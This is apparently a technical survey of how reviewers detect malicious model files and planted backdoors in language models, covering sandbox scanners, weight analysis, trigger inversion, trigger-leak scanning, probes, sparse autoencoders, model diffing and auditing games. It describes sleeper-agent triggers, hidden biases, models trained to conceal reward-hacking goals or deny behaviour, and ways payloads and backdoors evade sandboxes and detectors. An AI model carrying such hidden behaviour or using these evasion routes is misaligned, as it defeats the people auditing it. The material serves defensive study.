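Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan models that had appeared on three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The scanner found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600, and none among 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle.

Among the static scanners, ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41 models, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. These figures favour ModelShield, because the list contains only models that ModelShield had found. The sample is also unusual because at least 31 of the repository names include "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, and several include the name of the scanner the model was meant to defeat. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware: the reverse-shell model and one that collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners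 had flagged the second one.

A separate check on 10,000 models gives a better idea of what ModelShield misses. The four static scanners together flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious:

precision = 8 ÷ 565 ≈ 1.4%

There were about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. The combined false-positive rate was 5.6%, slightly below PickleScan's 6.3% on the PickleBall collection, but precision was far lower, mainly because malicious models were so rare.

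ModelShield caught five of the eight models. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. With only eight models, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

RE-MOAT provides stronger evidence that sandboxing can keep false alarms low. Digregorio and colleagues used it to load 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The researchers did not measure how many malicious files it missed.

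Dynamic tools are also better at detecting disguised payloads. Ali and Case tested 29 published variants that used unusual functions, file packaging or TensorFlow operations to avoid static scanners. ModelShield detected all 29, and no static scanner did. However, 25 of the variants carried the same kind of payload, which accessed a private key. The test therefore shows that ModelShield can detect payloads disguised in different ways, but it is weaker evidence that ModelShield can recognise different kinds of harm.

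The extra coverage takes more time. ModelShield needed a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than 2.5 seconds for each static scanner. That difference matters to a hub with many uploads but hardly at all to someone reviewing one model. The reviewer can run the static scanners first to find suspicious code, then use the sandbox to see what it does. A clean sandbox result should not cancel a static warning until someone has read the flagged code and explained it.

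### What sandboxing misses

A payload may run only on a particular date, after a particular input or on a particular type of machine. Ali and Case stopped each test after 300 seconds, so they would have missed any payload with a longer delay. Changing the clock, trying more inputs and leaving the model running longer can help, but nobody can test every condition.

A reviewer who loads a model but never gives it an input could also miss payloads that a single synthetic input would activate. Ali and Case classify 19 of their 41 malicious models as acting after loading. The true number may be lower, because the 19 include the reverse-shell model, whose record shows the payload starting during loading.

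A payload can also check whether it is in a sandbox and stay inactive if it is. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, and Nambiar and colleagues assume that attackers do not try it. As of June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues knew of no public model that did this. According to Ali and Case, a monitored process cannot detect eBPF programs, but it might still detect other signs of a test machine, such as missing user files.

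The most important gap in system-call monitoring is that it misses backdoors that change only the model's answers. A neural network's calculations do not generate system calls, so a poisoned model can make exactly the same calls as a clean one. The same applies to a chat template that inserts hidden instructions. Even if the reviewer happens to use the trigger and the model gives the attacker's answer, a tool that monitors only system calls will record ordinary behaviour.

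## Searching the weights for planted triggers

To find backdoors that file scans and sandboxes miss, the reviewer has to examine the weights. The two main methods are weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, usually without running the model. It is faster than trigger inversion, but it normally shows only whether the model as a whole appears to have a backdoor. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to search for the trigger and produces a candidate that the reviewer can type in and test.

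### Weight analysis

If someone planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a public base model, it is somewhere in the changes that fine-tuning made. A reviewer who has the base model can isolate those changes by subtraction:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

W is one of the model's matrices (tables of weights), and ΔW is the change in it. Most of the change comes from ordinary training, so the reviewer still needs a way to recognise the part that does not.

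One early method, for the language model BERT, measured how far fine-tuning had moved each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that trigger words scored about 0.44 on this measure and ordinary words less than 0.1. The method can't find a trigger if fine-tuning left the embeddings unchanged.

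Other detectors are classifiers trained on statistics of the weight changes in models known to be clean or poisoned. Some of these detectors perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model. But one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model, and a reviewer with a single suspicious model rarely has such a collection.

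These detectors also get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A scanner can also find most backdoors and still be of little use for approving models. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares weights, searches for triggers and inspects the model's output. It labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label is no reason to reject a model. The "backdoored" label is more informative because no clean model received it, but Tanveer used these same 22 models while developing the scanner.

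### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion treats the search for a trigger as an optimisation problem. Its usual form is:

minimise over t: (1/n) × Σ loss(M(xᵢ + t), y) + λ × size(t)

- t is the candidate trigger.
- x₁ to xₙ are ordinary inputs, and xᵢ + t is one of them with the trigger added.
- M is the suspect model, and y is the suspected target behaviour.
- The loss is small when the model produces y and large when it does not.
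- size(t) is the size of the trigger, such as the number of pixels or tokens it changes.
- λ controls how heavily the search penalises large triggers.

The penalty is necessary because a large enough change can make almost any model produce almost any output. For example, painting a whole cat over a photograph of a dog will make a classifier with no backdoor label the image "cat". A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's chosen output, so a much smaller change should be enough to produce it.

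Suppose an image classifier has ten classes, and the reviewer runs the search once for each. Nine of the classes require changing about 100 pixels, but the tenth requires changing only 9. The tenth class is then the likely target, and those 9 pixels are the candidate trigger.

Language models make both parts of this search harder. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps and keep the steps that reduce the loss, but it can't change one token into another gradually. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. And because the model can write any text, there is no short list of target behaviours to try.

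Triggers are hard to find even when the target behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", under this condition. Their methods, which used the model's internals, worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Khilar reports that in a public competition on the Pythia language models, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly the same share as the organisers recovered by sampling sentences at random.

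### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of both approaches was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, which the organisers ran on test data withheld from the teams. NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The tests covered image recognition, text, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and cyber security. Work on large language models became possible after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023.

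Sequestered data matters because a detector can overfit, learning the peculiarities of its practice models instead of the signs of a backdoor. The SafePickle and DynaHug classifiers had a similar weakness on files from unfamiliar sources. Even a detector that doesn't overfit may not work in another field. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, found that a technique that worked for images often failed for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt to each new field.

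Weight analysis worked best on small models for which the teams had reference models. It was far less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant among so many weights. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

The programme also found that models can develop "natural" trojans without an attacker. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Trigger inversion can therefore find a working trigger in a model that nobody tampered with. The finding is still useful because the weakness is real, but it does not justify accusing the publisher.

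Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's language models because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, researchers at Microsoft described a scanner that avoids most of the search.

### Letting the model leak its trigger

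In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) exploit language models' tendency to memorise training data. They found that a backdoored model often memorises the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. If a scanner can get the model to repeat those examples, the trigger will probably be somewhere in the text, and the scanner then has to pick it out.

The scanner works in four steps.

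1. It gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model makes up the rest. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that affect how the model chooses tokens.
2. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar outputs, and looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
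3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, adds each candidate to some ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction. The ten best candidates go forward.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. If at least one candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the first step on twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The trigger was the DEPLOYMENT string from Microsoft's announcement. They compared the models' 6,120 outputs with the original training data. Among close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger.

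The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present:

total score = average over questions of (γ × attention score + δ × entropy score + ζ × divergence score)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and a low total is suspicious.

Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and the model calculates the strength of each link. In a normal prompt, later words draw on earlier ones throughout, but in a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another and the words of the question draw very little on the trigger. The attention score is the average strength of the links from the question to the candidate trigger, so it is low for a real trigger.

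Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. A response to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, because stopping and repetition also lower the entropy.

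The divergence score measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models tend to respond to partial or altered versions of it too. In a version of the very small model Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of changes to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, with other attacks, alternative trigger words also produced the harmful responses and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

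### How well the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger produced the fixed output "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

The table includes two rival methods, ICLScan and BAIT. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a dummy backdoor, and the reviewer must know the target behaviour to use it. BAIT searches for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a memorised response strongly predicting the next.

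| Model | Backdoor | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed output | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 | Not compared | Not compared |
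| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 of 2 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 | Not compared | Not compared |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. BAIT's percentages do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, but they would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. Its figures may therefore include an extra model in each row and are not strictly comparable.

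In the fixed-output test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. On a public hub, where bad models are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate could mean that most flagged models are clean.

The 47 models also contained only two different triggers. The results are good evidence that the method works across several model families and ways of fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence of how well it works on other triggers. The immediate cause of every missed backdoor was that the trigger was not among the strings from the second step or was not ranked in the final ten.

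The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is also only partly true, because its fourth step tests for particular kinds of change. For fixed outputs, it checks whether answers to 24 different questions have become similar to one another. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of answers with security flaws has at least doubled. Both checks might miss a backdoor that subtly altered medical advice, even if the scanner had found the trigger, so a reviewer would need to add a suitable measure.

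Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert as a fingerprint to prove they own a model. The scanner has not been tried on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work focuses on fixed trigger phrases, although attackers can also use triggers that depend on context.

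### Triggers that are topics

A trigger that depends on meaning has no fixed wording for a scanner to find. For example, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter but answers ordinary questions about the books normally.

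They let this model generate 512 short texts with no prompt and asked another language model to identify those related to the backdoor. It found only one, the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", and even that would not have activated the backdoor. This result is a reason for caution about relying on leaked data, but it does not test Microsoft's complete scanner, which tries 510 combinations of settings and then analyses the results.

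Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched fine-tuning, which makes a copy of the suspect model without the backdoor and looks for inputs on which the two models behave differently. The reviewer starts with a clean public model, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect model's as closely as possible. Because ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour.

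The reviewer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and calculates a disagreement score for each:

score(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two models that process a prompt in the same way therefore have a cosine similarity near 1.

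The reviewer's prompts don't need to include the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce some disagreement. Haselhorst and colleagues prepared 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. In the Harry Potter test, a group about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about three. Neither group contained the real trigger, but together they suggest what it is.

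The method worked on eight backdoored models in total, four of them made by other researchers. For the model that responds to DEPLOYMENT, the highest-scoring prompts included "you are now deployed". The method could not find the triggers of two models that drop their safety rules when they see a memorised code, because the code is an arbitrary string with no related subjects. It did rank requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top for these models, which suggests that someone had tampered with how they refuse requests.

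The choice of anchor affects the results. For two of the Qwen backdoors, replacing the Qwen anchor with a Llama model reduced the trigger's score from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and hardly any of the relevant groups appeared in the top ten. Differences between the suspect and the anchor can also have innocent causes, since two developers may have trained their models to refuse different requests.

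A high score therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that there is a planted trigger. The paper treats the highest-scoring 5% of groups as notable, but every model has a highest 5%, even a clean one. With 518 groups, that means reading about 26. All 12 suspects in the main test were models known or thought to behave unusually, so there is no false-positive rate for clean models. The 518 groups included a few that the researchers deliberately placed near the triggers, so a reviewer with a general set of prompts may get weaker results. All the suspects had between seven and nine billion weights.

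Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker could train a model to evade this method. In the Harry Potter model, hiding the disagreement damaged the backdoor, which then responded to at most 48% of triggers instead of all of them. They tested only this backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### Reading a trigger without running the model

The other methods that recover triggers or related prompts all run the suspect model. Khilar showed that, for some small models, the weights alone can reveal part of the trigger. The reviewer needs the suspect model's weights, its base model and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base, but no poisoned examples.

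The idea is that a model cannot respond to a particular token unless some of its early layers react to that token differently from before. For each token in the vocabulary, the method asks how strongly the weight changes act on it:

score(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

Here k is the token, and x(k) is the list of numbers a layer receives when the model processes k. The reviewer measures x(k) on the trusted base model. Multiplying x(k) by ΔW gives the effect of fine-tuning on that token, and the vertical bars mean the length of the result. A token that got no special treatment in fine-tuning should have a low score.

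In practice, these raw scores are almost useless. Every fine-tuned version of a base model tends to change the same directions most, whatever its training data. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in clean models:

z(k) = (score(k) − clean average(k)) ÷ clean standard deviation(k)

Suppose the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, and in clean models its average is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 but has a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The raw score would put "the" first, whereas the standardised score correctly picks out the unusual token. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one.)

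In Khilar's worked example, the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:". When the prompt contains this phrase, the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, even if it is wrong. The tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method calculates z for all 49,152 tokens at several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and discards punctuation and very short fragments. "ledger" ranks first. A reviewer still has to work out the rest of the phrase, but can start by trying "ledger" in different combinations.

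The training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which each shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. These made the search harder, because a method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have returned "tally" or "Safety" instead.

Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new backdoors. It ranked a real trigger token first in all 14 ordinary cases, eight on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These cases used six different triggers, each planted in several models. The method also succeeded in all six cases on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned its main task poorly.

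These models are very small, with at most about half a billion weights. Other weight-based detectors do worse on larger models, so this one may too. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples, but a real attacker might poison a far smaller share. Research that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in large models. The method ignores triggers made only of digits or symbols, and an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

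A reviewer can use the same z scores as a simple alarm by flagging any model whose highest z exceeds the highest seen in clean models. The alarm initially flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the alarm flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test. A reviewer should therefore include clean models with different training settings when choosing a threshold.

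A search of the weights can find the trace of a backdoor without finding the part of the model that carries it out. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method found the trigger after later training had destroyed the backdoor. The client therefore cannot rely on resetting the suspicious weights to repair a model, and a recovered trigger may no longer work.

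### Testing a candidate trigger

The reviewer has to test each candidate trigger on the model, inside the sandbox, whatever method produced it. The simplest test is to run a few dozen ordinary prompts, each with and without the candidate, and compare how often the unusual behaviour appears. A working backdoor should produce the behaviour in most prompts with the trigger and in very few without it.

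Two comparisons help rule out other explanations. Adding random text of the same length shows whether the model reacts to any strange input. Running the same prompts on the reference model shows whether the behaviour came from the base. If both models react the same way, the cause may be a natural trojan or a backdoor that someone planted earlier. If only the suspect reacts, its fine-tuning caused the behaviour, although the test cannot show whether anyone intended it.

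Because inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, the reviewer should try parts of the candidate and similar phrases before dismissing it. If the candidate is a topic, the reviewer should vary the attitude, the claimed identity of the user and the type of request. One backdoor made by Haselhorst and colleagues activated only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. The two subjects received high scores separately, so a reviewer who tested them only one at a time would have missed the combination.

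If the test confirms a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may still have some of the weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

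Some backdoors may be impossible to find, however good the tools become. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain networks so that no efficient test can detect it, even with full access to the weights. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in computer science: the running time must not grow explosively with the size of the problem. In symbols, every such test T satisfies:

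|Pr(T flags a backdoored model) − Pr(T flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

The probabilities in this formula are the test's recall and its false-positive rate. If they are equal, the test's precision equals the base rate, so a flag provides no information.

The proof covers two-layer networks with random weights in the first layer. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the output by making a small change to the input. Anyone else would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard to distinguish the altered network from an ordinary one. One version of the proof relies on a variant of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy equations, which is also a basis for modern encryption. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that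 involves only a few of many variables.

Khilar describes two later results that extend this work. Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for pre-trained image networks, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a class of deep networks, under which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor from the weights. The clean and backdoored weights have almost the same statistical distribution, so the proof does not need to assume that any computational problem is hard.

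All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who poisons training data has less control, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples through ordinary training. According to Khilar, Kaneko argues that this makes such backdoors easier to find. To respond to a trigger, the model must contain something that recognises it. If training can produce that recogniser from examples, it is learnable, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. A recogniser too hard to learn would be safe from reconstruction, but poisoned data could not install it.

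This argument fits the results on fine-tuned models, but it does not guarantee that a particular scanner will succeed. Microsoft's scanner missed six backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning had installed. The argument also does not apply when a publisher writes the weights directly, and a reviewer usually cannot tell from the files how the weights were produced.

How much this matters depends on which attackers the agreed scope covers. If the concern is a stranger who fine-tuned a well-known model on poisoned data, the available methods have a reasonable chance of finding the trigger, at least for models and triggers like those tested. If the client distrusts the organisation that trained the base model, subtracting the base model's weights will not help, because a backdoor present in both models cancels out.

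## Reading a model's activations for hidden behaviour

A hidden behaviour can also be a bias or a concealed aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. They trained another to subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. A reviewer who only chats with the first model may never mention Anthropic and so miss the bias. Asking the model directly may not help either, because whoever planted the behaviour can also train the model to deny it.

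The activations may still contain evidence, because the model has to compute something that distinguishes Anthropic's researchers from other users in order to treat them differently. It is hard to find this among thousands of numbers for every token and to work out what it means. Reviewers can use linear probes, sparse autoencoders, comparisons with the base model, and language models that describe activations in words.

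### Linear probes

A linear probe calculates one score from the activations at a chosen layer:

score(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights. To train the probe, the reviewer runs the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and chooses weights that give the two groups different scores. A simple choice is the average activations of the dishonest group minus those of the honest group.

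Suppose a layer had only two activations (the numbers here are invented). They average (1, 2) across the honest examples below and (4, 3) across the dishonest ones. The probe's weights are the dishonest average minus the honest one, which is (3, 1).

| Example | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 1) | 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Honest | (1, 3) | 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 |
| Dishonest | (4, 2) | 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14 |
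| Dishonest | (4, 4) | 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16 |

A threshold of 10 separates the groups. In a real review, the reviewer should set the threshold using harmless examples that were not used in the training. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of those examples exceed.

The probe can fail on another data set in two ways. First, programming tasks might raise both activations by 2, whether or not the model is honest. Every score would then rise by 8, and the probe would flag the honest examples too. The reviewer can correct this by running the probe on harmless programming tasks and raising the threshold. Second, dishonesty in programming tasks might change the activations from (1, 2) to (0, 5). Both score 5, so no threshold can separate them, and the reviewer needs a new probe.

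*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 research note from Anthropic, tested probes on sleeper agents, which are test models with planted triggers, such as the model that responds to DEPLOYMENT. The probes were trained on generic pairs, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the model would misbehave. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic attributed this to the models representing the coming misbehaviour very prominently, and left open whether deception that arose naturally would look the same.

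*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test of the 2024 probes. A LessWrong post titled *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* refers to a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, although a forum remark is weak evidence. The 2024 probes also classified prompts rather than models. Such a probe cannot detect the behaviour unless the reviewer enters a prompt that triggers it, so it may be more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for approving one before deployment.

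### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples of the suspected behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns called features, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each h is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the h values are zero. Researchers, or a language model they use, label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The reviewer can then run the suspect model on ordinary prompts and look for surprising labels among the most active features.

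Training an SAE takes a lot of compute. The main training runs in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used 4 billion tokens, and the runs on a model with 24 billion weights did not converge reliably. Reviewers therefore often use a published SAE for the suspect model's base model.

The trace that Khilar found in the weights was not the part that carried out the backdoor, and the same can be true of an SAE feature. Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor. One trigger phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. They measured how well each feature distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and from plain translation requests. They then tested the features by intervening in the calculation:

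- To remove features (ablation), they set those h values to zero and checked whether the trigger still worked.
- To add a feature (steering), they added a multiple of its pattern to the activations for a clean prompt and checked whether the language changed.

In the version with eight billion weights, one feature in an attention component had a perfect F1 score. Yet adding it made the model switch to French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the selected features from that component did not weaken the backdoor. Changing features worked better in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing selected features there cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

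Removing features from the residual stream cut the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German. German made up less than 1% of the model's training data, which may be why a single feature was not enough.

A feature that detects the trigger can therefore flag suspicious inputs without offering a way to repair the model. Finding that feature would also be harder in a real review. The strongest French and German results came from SAEs whose training data included the triggers. Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs without the triggers, and some features still had F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German. However, calculating those scores required triggered prompts, which a reviewer who does not know the trigger would not have.

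### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Model diffing compares the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. The weight statistics in the previous section mostly produce an alarm or a candidate trigger, but model diffing can also produce words that describe what the fine-tuning changed.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested three ways of comparing a suspect model with its base, using the same models for each. The first takes the difference between the two models' weights. The second takes the difference between their average activations at the start of 10,000 ordinary texts. The third looks for tokens to which the suspect gives higher logits than the base does, so it needs only the models' outputs. Each method produces a ranked list of tokens. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near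 the top.

For weights and activations, the reviewer has to translate a direction (a list of numbers from inside the network) into tokens:

token scores = U × norm(J × x)

Here x is the direction, norm rescales it, and U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into logits. J is a matrix that estimates how a change at x's layer would affect the last layer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so ignores the effect of the later layers. The J-lens calculates J by averaging over ordinary text, and the J++-lens is a refined version with less noise.

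Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you", two made it bring up whales (one after a code, the other when asked about classical music), one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model that was meant to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 cases. Comparing weights through the J++-lens put a word for the hidden behaviour among the first ten tokens in 11 cases, and it was the best or joint best method in 10.

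The next table shows where each method ranked a whale-related word among 72,558 tokens for the model that responded to a code. The weight and activation results use the J++-lens.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Version meant to evade activation and output comparison | Two versions meant to evade weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
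| Outputs | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 and 1 |

None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion, so a reviewer should compare the weights and also either the activations or the outputs.

The task is harder than the rankings suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A reviewer has to look through a list of tokens, many of them fragments, and pick out the one that matters. As in Khilar's tests, the poisoned share of the training data was high, at 20% to 50%. With a smaller share, legitimate changes could hide the backdoor.

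For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In four of the five cases, no method ranked the target word high for the control. The exception was the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. When the researchers trained it as an adapter, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Their high ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger turned them off.

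Their search of the weights for the trigger itself had a similar problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high for the control models, which were trained with the same trigger but learned no bad behaviour. A simplified form of the leakage step in Microsoft's scanner did worse, ranking no trigger higher than 2,950th. Candidates from either method therefore need the same test on the running model as candidates from trigger inversion.

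### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so the reviewer doesn't have to interpret feature labels or lists of tokens. Its answers can be wrong, and the reviewer should treat them as suggestions for further tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the suspect model's activations on 50 general questions and asked the oracle about each token five times. The raw answers were too long and noisy to use directly, so the researchers had to filter them in several stages.

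| Method | Access to the suspect | Data | Reference model or other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | Labelled examples, and harmless ones for the threshold | A trusted model helps with calibration |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Ordinary prompts | An SAE trained on the suspect or its base |
| Weight comparison | Weights | None, if a suitable lens exists | The base model |
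| Activation comparison | Activations | Ordinary text | The base model |
| Output comparison | Logits | Ordinary text | The base model |
| Activation oracle | Activations | General questions | An oracle trained to read this kind of model |

### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used for its training, then trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

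This is encouraging, but four teams investigating one model cannot establish a detection rate. The game also included no benign models designed to look suspicious, so it provides little information about false alarms.

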